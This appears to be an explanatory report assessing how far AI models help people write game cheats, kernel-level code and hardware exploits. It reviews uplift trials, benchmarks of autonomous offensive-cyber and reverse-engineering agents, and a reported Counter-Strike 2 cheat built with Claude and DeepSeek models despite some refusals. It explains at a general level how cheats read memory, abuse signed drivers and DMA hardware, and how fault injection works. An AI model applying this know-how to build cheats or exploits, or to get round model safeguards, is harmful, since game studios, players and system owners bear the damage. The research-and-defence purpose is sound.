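# AI-assisted creation of game cheats and low-level hardware exploits: the evidence on skill barriers and the options for defenders

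## What does it take to write a cheat, a driver or a hardware exploit?

A game cheat is software or a device that gives a player an advantage the game's rules forbid. Some cheats are trivial to make, but others require the skills of a professional security researcher because they must reach parts of a computer that the makers of the game, the operating system or the chip have tried to close off. Studios respond with anti-cheat, meaning software and server checks that detect or block cheats. Over two decades, the contest has moved from the game into the operating system and then into the hardware. Few people could work at that level, because it takes reverse engineering (working out what a program or device does without its source code or design) and a close knowledge of how processors and memory behave. AI models can now explain compiled programs and write low-level code on request, but how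 much of that expertise they replace depends on what it was needed for.

### The layers of a computer

Programs on a computer have different levels of access to it. Games, browsers and other ordinary applications run in what Windows calls user mode. Microsoft explains that each one gets a private stretch of memory that other applications cannot modify, and that if one crashes, the others keep running. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory and hardware for every other program. Most drivers, the programs that usually operate a device such as a graphics card, also run in the kernel. All kernel code shares one memory space, so a driver that writes to the wrong place can corrupt the operating system, and a driver that crashes brings down the whole machine.

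Since 64-bit Vista, Windows has therefore loaded a kernel driver only if it carries a digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who vouches for the file and that nobody has altered it since. (Microsoft tightened the rule in April 2026.)

Some machines run a hypervisor, a layer below the kernel that restricts what even the kernel may do. Microsoft's *Virtualization Based Security System Resource Protections* describes a design that assumes malicious code may already have taken over the kernel, so the hypervisor has to keep certain processor settings and secrets out of the kernel's reach.

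When a PC powers on, the boot firmware on its motherboard runs first, with unrestricted access to the machine, and starts a chain of programs that ends with the operating system. In the scheme Microsoft describes for Windows 11, each stage verifies the signature of the next. No earlier stage exists to verify the first one, so console makers put its code permanently into the silicon, where nobody can rewrite it.

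Code that controls a lower layer of a machine can defeat checks made above it, because a program can get information about the rest of the machine only through the layer beneath. For example, an anti-cheat in user mode has to request another program's memory from the kernel, and a cheat that controls the kernel can change what comes back. */dev/null*, a post by Riot Games, the studio behind League of Legends, describes this problem. Riot responded by putting its own anti-cheat in the kernel too.

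That only moves the problem to the firmware. In December 2025 Riot Games described a flaw in PC motherboards from several manufacturers. Their firmware reported to Windows that a protection against rogue devices was active during startup, although it had not set the protection up properly. Windows had to rely on that report. Two Riot employees who work on anti-cheat found the flaw, according to the vulnerability record (Sarvepalli, 2025).

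This protection guards against misuse of direct memory access (DMA), a hardware feature that lets an attached device read or write memory without going through the processor. Network and graphics cards need DMA to work at a decent speed. A cheater can install a card that uses it to copy the game's memory, often to a second computer, so no cheat software has to run on the gaming PC. Riot calls DMA cheats the most effective and most expensive kind.

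### What a cheat has to do

Two kinds of cheat dominate online shooting games, according to *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a University of Birmingham-led study of eleven such games and the market in cheats for them. One kind shows the player things the game is meant to hide, especially opponents behind walls. The other, the aimbot, aims for the player, and modern versions imitate human movement so that other players do not notice. Both depend on information the game already holds. To draw an opponent in time, the game needs his position a moment before he steps round the corner, and the first kind of cheat uses that position to show him early. Automation matters more in other games, where bots play unattended or scripts perform difficult moves with perfect timing.

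To write a cheat that reads information from a game, a developer must first find where that information is stored in memory. This is hard because a finished game is a huge set of machine instructions without the names and comments its programmers wrote. A player's health, for example, is a number in memory that the game reaches by following a chain of addresses. Cheat developers either study the code without running it or run the game and see which values change when something happens on screen. Studios scramble their code to slow down both methods. Once the developer has found the data, the cheat needs to access it from inside the game's process or from outside, and anti-cheat software monitors both routes.

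A working cheat must also stay undetected for as long as anyone uses it. If a studio detects it, the studio may ban the user's account, and may also ban the computer by recording the serial numbers of its components.

Developers who sell a cheat have to keep maintaining it. In their Black Hat security conference talk *Watching the Watchers*, Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) showed how a game update moves the values a cheat relies on, so its developer has to find them again. They also described a defence that gives every player a slightly different copy of the game and keeps changing it. The developer must then produce a cheat for each copy or write one that copes with the differences, and either takes a lot of time.

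### The player owns the machine

Most computer security protects a device's owner from outsiders, but in cheating the owner is the attacker, or at least the attacker's willing customer. Researchers call this a man-at-the-end attack, in which the person at the end has both the device and the software he wants to tamper with.

Windows was never built to resist the owner of a home PC, who is normally its administrator. Under its published criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix, Microsoft commits to keeping ordinary programs out of the kernel, but not administrators. Administrators "are in control of the security of a device", in Microsoft's words, and can disable its protections or remove its updates. The owner can therefore reach the kernel without any flaw that Microsoft has committed to fix, and can also open the case and plug in a card.

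Cheating is hard mostly because the anti-cheat can block the game from running. Windows has a test mode in which driver developers can load their own unapproved code, but most kernel-level anti-cheats will not start a game while it is on. Cheat sellers are also limited because their customers run normal copies of Windows and will not rebuild their machines. Collins and colleagues therefore assume a weaker attacker than the textbook one, a user on unmodified Windows without kernel privileges, facing an anti-cheat that may have them. They write that the defender ought to win if everything worked as designed, but they found cheats on sale for all eleven games.

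Part of the explanation is the vulnerable-driver attack, which exploits a flaw in a legitimately signed driver to gain control of the kernel. A signature confirms a driver's origin but not the quality of its code, and hardware companies have signed many drivers with serious bugs. Ransomware gangs use the same attack against antivirus products. The Black Hat speakers examined four drivers that criminals had abused this way and found that several anti-cheats blocked all four. They judged that cheat makers and anti-cheat makers move faster than the malware world.

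Owning a device does not give the owner full control over it. Microsoft lists the separation enforced by its hypervisor as a security boundary and intends to fix breaches of it. Games consoles are stricter because the buyer never gets administrator rights. Running unapproved code on one requires an exploit in the full sense, meaning code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain control the maker did not intend.

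### Four kinds of work

Writing a cheat can thus take anywhere from an evening of tinkering to years of research. This section separates four kinds of work by what each required before capable AI models arrived.

A simple script presses keys or clicks the mouse on a schedule, or reacts to something visible on the screen. Writing one takes beginner-level programming skills, an ordinary computer and perhaps an evening. If the script misfires, its author can change a line and try again, though the studio may ban them if it notices the pattern. This general type of cheating is common. Over a period of some months, Riot Games found a scripter or botter in as many as one in 15 League of Legends games worldwide, and in up to one in five in some regions, though that count does not separate crude scripts from elaborate ones.

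A cheat that reads memory requires different skills. The developer has to follow machine code, use a debugger, and understand how a program lays out its data. The equipment is still one PC with free tools. Künstner, Olsen and Skejø-Andresen (2024) built such a cheat for Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III as part of their master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, *From Exploit to Enforcement*. It drew boxes around opponents, showed their names, weapons and where they were looking, and included a radar and an aimbot. The game had kernel-level anti-cheat, so it was not the easiest target. The three students, who were near the end of a cyber security degree, built the cheat, surveyed cheaters and wrote a hundred pages within one spring semester. A semester is therefore an upper limit on the time, and a security degree is a fair indication of the skill, though the thesis doesn't prove that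 anyone needs the degree. Chatbots already existed, so this is not a perfectly clean baseline for work without AI, but coding agents (AI models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision) were still rudimentary. Mistakes at this level usually crash the cheat or the game, and the developer restarts it.

Mistakes matter more in kernel code. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, calls the Windows kernel "intensely complex" and warns that a driver can easily crash the system. Developers need to understand the hardware and rules that ordinary programmers never meet, such as which operations are safe at which moment. A sensible developer tests on a second machine, real or virtual. Even experts cause crashes. When the Black Hat speakers tried to imitate one anti-cheat's method of monitoring the kernel, a Windows safeguard against tampering halted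 their computer. A good programmer new to this work would probably have planned for it to take months. An honest developer also needs official approval, for which Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* requires a verified company certificate, a battery of tests and a submission to Microsoft for signing. A cheat developer cannot openly seek that approval and needs somebody else's faulty driver or another way into the kernel. Both can tolerate few failures, because a bug that appears on one customer's machine in a thousand still crashes that customer's whole computer.

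A physical attack on a chip is the furthest of these tasks from ordinary programming. Microsoft's Xbox One resisted such attacks for about twelve years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented one at a conference in 2026. He used fault injection, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip makes a mistake. The code he attacked, the first that the console runs, is only about 19 kilobytes long, and Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the attack needs two separate faults in the same startup. Each succeeds about one time in a hundred, so both succeed about one time in ten thousand. Those odds apply only after the equipment is tuned, which took millions of runs. If a run lasted one second, a million would take eleven and a half days. The magazine attributes the result to deep reverse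 engineering, custom hardware and large automated campaigns, and reports no help from AI.

A single failed attempt in this kind of work is a minor setback, since the console just restarts, but the researcher must put up with failing almost every time, for weeks, without knowing whether success is possible. Advice can shorten the reverse engineering, but it cannot supply the laboratory equipment or make the console restart faster.

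### Three meanings of a lower barrier

People who say that AI "lowers the barrier" to cheats or exploits may mean any of three things. Beginners may succeed at something they could not have done without it. Experts may do in a day what used to take a month. Or more people may try, whatever their skill, because trying has become easy and pleasant.

The number of working cheats that appear in a year is roughly the number of people who try, times the share who succeed, times the number of cheats each successful developer makes. If 1,000 people try, 2% succeed and each successful developer makes one cheat, the total is 20. Doubling all three factors raises it to 160. The factors also affect each other. The newcomers AI attracts will on average know less than those who tried before them, so the success rate may fall while the number of successes rises.

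Each meaning needs different evidence. Testing whether beginners succeed requires experiments that give novices a task with and without a model. Researchers call the difference between the two groups uplift. For experts, the relevant measure is how long the work takes, so an experiment in which novices still cannot write a kernel driver is weak evidence about whether a professional now writes one in half the time. In the cheat business, the most useful measure would be how quickly a developer repairs a cheat after a game update, because much of the labour goes into repairs. Forum posts, reports to studios and bans give some indication of how many people try, but most of them record people who failed or got caught.

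The number of people who use cheats may not rise as much as the number who can write them. Collins and colleagues estimate that 30,000 to 174,000 people a month already buy cheats from the 80 websites they studied. The barrier for these customers was the price, so someone who makes a cheat with an AI model may be a former buyer rather than a new cheater.

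## How much do AI models help people who lack the expertise?

Researchers have compared how people perform with and without AI models in reverse engineering and in attacks on computer systems, but not in writing cheats. The participants used models from 2024 and 2025 as assistants and did much of the work themselves. Coding agents now do most of that work alone, so the newer evidence comes mainly from tests without human subjects.

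### Reading a compiled program with an assistant

Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering for *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Even the novices reported an average of two years of experience, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers looked for people who had already tried AI in this kind of work.

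Each participant analysed two small programs of about 450 lines. One imitated a server that takes commands over a network, and the other managed encrypted files. Both held a secret, and participants had to explain in writing how somebody could get at it. Each participant had AI for only one of the two programs, chosen at random. They all used IDA Pro, a professional tool that turns machine instructions back into something like source code. With AI switched on, the tool could also summarise a piece of the program, suggest names for its parts, recognise standard algorithms, look for security flaws and answer questions in a chat. The default model was GPT-4o. Participants could not run the programs or use a debugger.

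Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with seven points for particular facts, such as a weakness in how the program made its keys, and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the points. Basque and colleagues then calculated a comprehension rate by dividing the score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of 98% before rounding. The study detected no difference between novices using AI and the experts, but with 24 people in each group, it could have missed one.

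(The paper also gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would shrink the gain to about a sixth. That figure is probably an average over both programs, with and without AI, because the scores printed beside it match the averages for all sessions.)

A rate is an odd measure of skill, though. Someone who noted two correct facts and stopped after 15 minutes would score 0.13, higher than the 0.10 for someone who solved the whole problem in 80 minutes. Participants could stop whenever they felt satisfied, even if their answers were wrong. The scoring also suited the models, because five of the fourteen factual points were for naming a standard algorithm, such as a common method of encryption, which the models did best. They correctly named 85% of the functions (the separate blocks that make up a program) that contained such algorithms, compared with 66% for people working by hand. So the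 study shows that AI helped people with some training understand a small program faster, but not that twice as many of them could finish the job.

The experts gained almost nothing overall from using AI. With it, they worked through four standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. One expert called the assistant "a hit or miss on usefulness". Frequent AI users asked fewer questions but understood no more than the others.

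The feature that looked for security flaws did the most harm. Three participants described a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, that did not exist. In each case the model had suggested it, and each participant spent at least 231% more time than average on the function in question. People who used this feature more also tended to score lower, although those who were already lost may simply have turned to it more often. AI did not make errors more common in general. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from people working without AI. (A summary published by EURECOM, a French research institute that took part, attributes false leads in about 20% of sessions to AI, which the paper does not support.)

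How participants used the assistant mattered more than how often they used it. The ten fastest asked it 29 questions on average and the ten slowest asked 37. Nine of the ten fastest usually asked all their questions about a function when they first looked at it, then moved on. Better understanding was associated with names that participants chose themselves, but not with names the model filled in. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name helps an analyst understand the code. If so, a novice who lets the model choose the names may get an answer without learning much, and will be no better prepared when the next game update breaks the cheat.

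For cheats, this evidence is relevant to the early work of finding where a game stores its information. A commercial game is thousands of times longer than 450 lines, and the models already did worse on functions of more than 40 lines. Neither program contained the scrambling that studios use. However, a cheat developer can detect a made-up memory address by running the game, because the box meant to surround an opponent will appear in the wrong place.

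### A randomised trial of whole attacks

Understanding a program is only one step in an attack. To study whole attacks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised controlled trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half, chosen at random, had access to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the rest worked without AI.

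The participants attempted three attack chains, in which each step depends on the one before. The work covered networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically skilled participants.

The gains were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced gaps of that size. In an invented but realistic example, the 157 participants are divided evenly between two skill levels, and between having AI and not having it, so each group has about 39 people. Of the novices, 12 of the 39 without AI finish, compared with 19 of the 39 with it. This gap of 18 percentage points comes from a difference of only seven people, and the usual margin of error is about 21 points in either direction. The true effect could therefore be anything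 from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39.

The idea that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain. It depends on the difference between 18 and 5, each of which has its own error. In groups of 39, a difference of 13 points would have a margin of error of roughly 30 points. The difference is in the same direction as the NDSS result, and Aguirre and colleagues note that other studies have found AI narrowing gaps in skill. But the trial was too small to settle the matter, and a statistically insignificant result does not show that AI did not help.

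Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could show little about uplift. If nearly everyone in both groups scores zero, the groups look the same even when one of them got further. Chains are also unforgiving. A participant with a 70% chance of getting through each of eight steps has about a 6% chance of finishing, and raising every step to 80% lifts that only to 17%. In a group of 39 that would mean six or seven people finishing instead of about two, a gap that is easy to miss in so small a group even though the help was real at every step. A chatbot also leaves a lot to its user, who has to carry out the advice, describe what happened and notice when the advice was wrong. (The models sometimes refused to answer as well, which slowed people down.)

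The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but did not help them equally at every stage. This matters for cheats because many would-be cheat developers presumably give up on the first evening, when the tools don't work and the tutorials are out of date. Help at that point could lead more people to keep trying, even if few ever finish.

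Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences are also not statistically significant. They compare only the people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. The true effect on speed would be larger than the figures suggest if AI helped some slow participants finish, and smaller if it mainly helped quick learners who would otherwise have failed.

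### The same challenges with a coding agent

Within a month of publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total fees. Nearly all the human participants had failed the harder challenges, despite having eight hours and help from chatbots.

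RAND tested the agent itself this time, with no new participants and no comparison group. The researchers typed plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They infer that anybody able to install Claude Code could have got the same result. The inference is sensible for these challenges because the operator contributed so little. But the researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, knew what success looked like, and could tell a stuck process from a slow one. A novice choosing his own target may lack all of these advantages.

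The follow-up also changed two things at once. It used newer models, and it had them act on the computer themselves instead of advising a person who did, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so some runs may look a little better than they would have from a fresh start.

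Even so, the result changes what uplift means. A person's own skill still decides much of the outcome when they work with an assistant, but if an agent can finish the task alone, a novice and an expert who give it the same instructions will get about the same result, and the uplift for the novice is nearly the whole task. Operators' results then depend on how much model use they can pay for. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to get that improvement.

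There is evidence in the other direction. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not assigned at random, so those with agents may have differed in other ways. The contest also predates many of the models described below. Still, both results can be right. Skill may matter little when the agent can solve a problem alone but a great deal when the problem is just beyond its reach, because somebody then has to recognise a promising lead and drop a bad one.

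Real misuse also hints at a narrower skill gap. Anthropic examined people who had used its models for cyberattacks and found that the least skilled used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques an attacker used was once a reasonable sign of their ability but no longer is, though using a technique doesn't mean succeeding with it.

### How quickly the agents are improving

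AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon. Its researchers collect security tasks, including reverse engineering, and estimate how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends.

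By then the test was becoming too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks, and on few of the longest, so specialists estimated the rest. The time horizons of the best models are therefore rough, though leaving out any one earlier model hardly changed the trend.

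The May figures also came from tests that limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. In July AISI showed that this limit had hidden some of the models' ability. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took 50 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to 14 with a budget of 50 million tokens. It was doubling every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The 14-hour figure probably relies on extrapolation, because no task in the May version of the suite was that long.

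An outside estimate from Lyptus Research found slower growth, with time horizons doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. It used a 50% success rate, which is easier to reach, and found horizons of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. A larger budget again helped, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

Performance on single tasks is weak evidence of how well a model can carry out a long operation, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. In both ranges, the model started inside the network and nobody was defending it.

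KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes the most recent result, from December 2026, in which two models solved the hardest range the institute had built, which contained no planted flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their risk.

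### Reverse engineering on the scale of a small game

Time horizons combine many skills, but the SRE-Bench benchmark isolates reverse engineering, and it includes games (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*). Specialists spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs from scratch. The programs average about 17,000 lines and have never been public, so a model cannot recognise them from its training. The researchers compiled them in different ways and added protections to some, such as encrypted code and checks for debuggers, to produce 262 versions with six tasks each. A version counts as solved only if the agent completes all six.

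The precaution against recognition proved important. When the researchers changed about 200 lines of a well-known public compression program, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 both solved every version, at two or three dollars per version. On an original compression program of realistic size, the same models needed 10 to 30 times the money and time, and GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight versions. Many commercial games use engines whose workings are widely documented, so a cheat developer's agent may start with knowledge that SRE-Bench was designed to exclude.

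In the first results, the best model solved 31.5% of the versions, according to the *SRE-Bench* project page from Columbia University's DAPLab. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra. In the publicly available setting, it solved 149 of the 181 versions that produced a gradable result (82%), at an average cost of $13.50 and in an average of 18 minutes. The other 81 versions produced no score, mostly because the model refused the work on safety grounds.

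The game is a dungeon crawler with 20 floors, played in a text window, in four editions of about 20,000 lines each. Six hidden behaviours never occur in ordinary play. The agent has to work out from the compiled program what triggers them, and then submit a sequence of moves that does so. Making a cheat requires similar analysis, because the developer also has to find out how the game stores its state and what changes it. But the agent doesn't have to read a running game's memory or draw on the screen, and there is no anti-cheat software.

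Games were hard for the earlier models. On 1 September 2026, the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), listed five models, none of which had fully solved any version of the game. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed an average of 3.5 of the six tasks. GPT-6 Astra has no public score for games because none of its runs on them could be graded. But OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their models internally, without safeguards or limits on spending, and Spence and colleagues report those results. The rates for games below are averages over the four programming languages.

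| Model, without safeguards | All programs solved, one attempt | Games solved, one attempt | Games solved, at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 53.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 17.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 5.1% | 15.6% |

The models in the lower three rows have similar overall scores but did far worse on games than the two leaders, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it can reverse-engineer a game. The last column slightly overstates the leaders' performance, because the graders knew which of the four attempts was right and an ordinary user would have to find out. With a cheat, that is often easy, since the user can start the game and check.

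Protection greatly reduced most models' scores but barely affected the best model's. In the public setting, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each point it earned cost about 1.5 times as much. Scrambling the code has long delayed attackers because undoing it took scarce human labour, but it may now delay the strongest agents much less. Big commercial games can have millions of lines of code, and nobody has shown that these results hold at that scale. No people attempted the tasks, so SRE-Bench does not show how the agents compare with a human expert.

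### What changes when somebody defends the game

None of these studies asked anyone to make a cheat, so applying them to cheats is a matter of judgement. The biggest difference is that cheat makers face an active defender. RAND's challenge systems and the networks in the two ranges AISI described in May were passive. SRE-Bench has protections, but they are fixed. Anti-cheat software monitors the machine while the game runs, and the studio behind it can study a new cheat and change its detection the following week. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, and AISI has begun adding defences to its own.

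A challenge also ends once the attacker has the secret, whereas a cheat has to keep working. If an anti-cheat has a 5% chance of catching a particular cheat on any one day, the cheat has about a 21% chance of surviving a month. An agent that builds a working cheat in an hour has therefore done only part of what a seller needs.

Detection is also hard to learn from. Coding agents do well when they can try something, see it fail and correct it, as most of the tests above allow. A cheat that reads the wrong address fails at once, so an agent can fix it. But if the studio waits a few weeks before banning an account, neither the agent nor its user can easily tell which of the cheat's actions led to the ban. The closest parallel in the human studies is the invented buffer overflow, where participants followed a confident suggestion that they had no quick way to check. A novice who asks a model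 whether his cheat will be detected is in much the same position, whereas an experienced developer at least knows how past cheats were caught.

A cheater has some advantages over the attacker in a typical security challenge, who has to break in first. He owns the machine, usually has administrator rights and can test as often as he likes on an account he doesn't mind losing. If the cheat is for his own use, it also needs to work on only one computer, and few other people will see it. He therefore avoids much of what makes selling cheats difficult, including supporting customers' different hardware and the risk that the studio buys a copy to examine.

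Agents may help most with repairing cheats after game updates. A developer doing this already knows the program and what to look for, and can check the result by starting the game. The work is repetitive, with a clear goal and quick feedback, and agents have done well on such work in these tests. This help would benefit professional sellers at least as much as beginners. The near-zero gain for experts in the NDSS study is weak evidence against that, because those experts had GPT-4o to explain code but no agent to do the work.

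A trial to settle the question would give novices a protected test game defended by a live anti-cheat team, and let half of them use a current AI agent. It would measure how many in each group produced a working cheat and, more importantly, how many days each cheat lasted.

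## Are AI models being used to write game cheats?

AI models are almost certainly being used to write game cheats, since programmers of every kind now use them and a cheat is a program. But there is little public evidence of how often this happens or how well it works. In November 2026 a blogger showed a cheat that two models had reportedly helped to write, and the head of an anti-cheat company says that cheat makers now work faster. The effect on online games depends more on the trade in cheats than on such cases, because many cheaters buy their cheats and have never needed to write code.

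### Two things called "AI cheats"

News reports use "AI cheat" to mean either a cheat that recognises images while the game runs or one whose code a language model wrote, even if the cheat itself contains no AI.

An image-recognition cheat copies the picture on the player's screen and passes it to a small neural network trained to spot opponents. It then works out how far to move the aim and sends that movement to the game as if it came from an ordinary mouse. SecureWorld's *AI Is Cheating at Video Games* (2026) describes versions that do the recognition on a second computer, so an anti-cheat on the gaming PC finds no cheat program and no tampering with memory. The article calls this undetectable, but also says studios can detect it by looking for mouse movements that are too straight, fast or precise for a human hand. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Internet Gaming Firms Move to Thwart AI-Distilled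 Cheating Ecosystems* (2026) reports that Chinese security teams already catch such cheats this way, and that sellers invent claims of undetectability. Because these cheats have only the picture to work from, they can't find an opponent who is hidden behind a wall.

Image-recognition cheats are older than coding agents. *GAN-Aimbots* (2022), a paper on aimbots that use machine learning, appeared months before ChatGPT. A coding model can write the code around a vision model, so some cheats may involve both. But a rise in image-recognition cheats is weak evidence that language models are helping people write cheats.

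### The Counter-Strike 2 demonstration

The blogger's video showed a cheat for Valve's team shooter Counter-Strike 2. The cheat highlighted opponents through walls and aimed automatically. The blogger said that Claude Fable 5.2 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped make it, for $20. Nobody had independently checked the cheat when Antipov (2026) reported the case for the Russian security site SecurityLab on 16 November.

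If the video is genuine, somebody used ordinary commercial models to build both main functions of a shooter cheat. The work may also have been quick. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the part that involved this model took a week at most, although the blogger could have started earlier with other models or somebody else's code.

The $20 is a poor measure of what the cheat cost because it leaves out the blogger's labour and any other tools. Antipov points out that it matches the price of one month of Claude's Pro subscription. If the work took 30 hours and the blogger's time was worth $20 an hour, the total cost would be $620, with the subscription making up about 3%.

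The blogger's level of skill is unknown, and it matters more than the price. The program reportedly followed an analysis of the game's files and a series of requests to the models, but it isn't clear who did the analysis. Anyone who can do that analysis unaided already has much of the expertise needed to write a cheat. Claude refused some requests, and the published material doesn't show which model wrote which part. The case therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards failed or whether DeepSeek's model did all the important work.

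It is also unclear how much of the cheat was new. People were cheating in Counter-Strike long before these models existed, and much of what they learned is public. *Playing by Unwritten Rules*, a thesis from Royal Holloway, University of London, studies two forums with more than 7 million posts, where members share cheats and expertise. The blogger could have started from such material, and some of it may have been in the models' training data. In SRE-Bench, models were far better at analysing a slightly altered public program than an original one, so success with Counter-Strike may not carry over to a new game with an unfamiliar engine.

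The largest gap in the evidence is whether the cheat evaded detection. Antipov found no information about whether the blogger had tested it against Valve Anti-Cheat, how long it kept working, or whether Valve banned the account. According to *GAN-Aimbots*, Valve's system checks for the signatures of known cheats and also uses a neural network to look for suspicious mouse movement. A cheat that one person wrote for private use has no known signature at first, so the signature check would probably miss it, but the neural network could catch an aimbot regardless of who wrote it.

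Even professional cheat sellers have trouble avoiding detection. In October 2026, Counter-Strike 2 players reported stricter anti-cheat and a wave of bans, after which some sellers told their clients to stay out of ranked matches for a while. Valve did not explain what it had changed. Keeping a cheat on the market through a month like that is much harder than making one that works for the length of a video.

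### What people in the industry say

In Insider Gaming's *Anti-Cheat CEO Reveals The Desperate Truth Behind Cheating in Games*, Andrew Wailes, chief executive of Play Safe ID, says that cheat developers also have AI and that "they can iterate and test much quicker". He names no model, game or seller and gives no figure for the gain. He also has a commercial interest in the claim. Play Safe ID identifies players across several games and bans a cheater from all of them, which appeals more to studios if they think their technical defences are failing. His claim is still plausible, because coding agents are best at quick cycles of changing and testing code.

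Others in the industry put more weight on the money behind cheats. In August 2026, Tom van Dijck, a senior software engineer at Arc Raiders developer Embark Studios, said that his small team faced "an $8 billion industry" and would need thousands of developers to counter the cheats, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders still has a cheating problem*. Embark had just banned 15,000 accounts in one day. Van Dijck isn't selling anti-cheat to other studios, but he does have to explain to players why they keep meeting cheaters.

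Anybrain, a company that sells AI-based anti-cheat and works with Embark, surveyed 250 American and British game developers. Of these, 51% said cheating had cost them players or revenue, and almost half admitted that cheaters often got round their protections (Berlik, 2026, *Cheaterzy kosztują twórców graczy i pieniądze. Ponad połowa studiów odczuła skutki oszustw*). The survey isn't evidence that AI has changed this, since cheaters were getting round protections long before AI could help them. Anybrain also benefits commercially when studios worry about cheating.

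Two other pieces of evidence are indirect. ChinaTechNews reports that Tencent, the Chinese games company, uses large language models to simulate how attackers would reverse-engineer its software, so that it can fix weaknesses first. This suggests that Tencent thinks the models could help attackers, though the article is openly partisan about Chinese industry. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports that Fiedler, a specialist in game networking, warned game programmers that AI can now find vulnerabilities in their code.

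### Few people write cheats, many buy them

*GAN-Aimbots* notes that all players have the same game code, so a cheat written by one person works for everyone once it is shared. The people who can write cheats have therefore always been a small fraction of the people who use them.

A cheat seller described a typical small business to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime. The seller owned the website and handled customer support, while a single developer wrote the cheats. They charged a subscription to pay for the constant repairs that game patches require. Some other sites sell cheats that don't work, according to the podcast.

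Larger operations split the work further. Activision's Ricochet team, which runs the anti-cheat for Call of Duty, published an account of the trade in September 2026. According to Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight*, developers often avoid customers and leave them to main vendors, resellers and support teams. The same cheat may be sold under several names, so the market looks more varied than it is. Activision says it has disrupted more than 375 reseller operations and helped shut down 31 main vendors.

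Sellers also depend on a second market that helps banned players return to the game. After a ban, a cheater needs another account and often a spoofer, a tool that disguises the computer's hardware so that the studio doesn't recognise it. Using AI to write cheat code doesn't help supply stolen accounts.

### How large is the trade?

Estimates run from under $13 million a year to $29 billion, mainly because they count different things.

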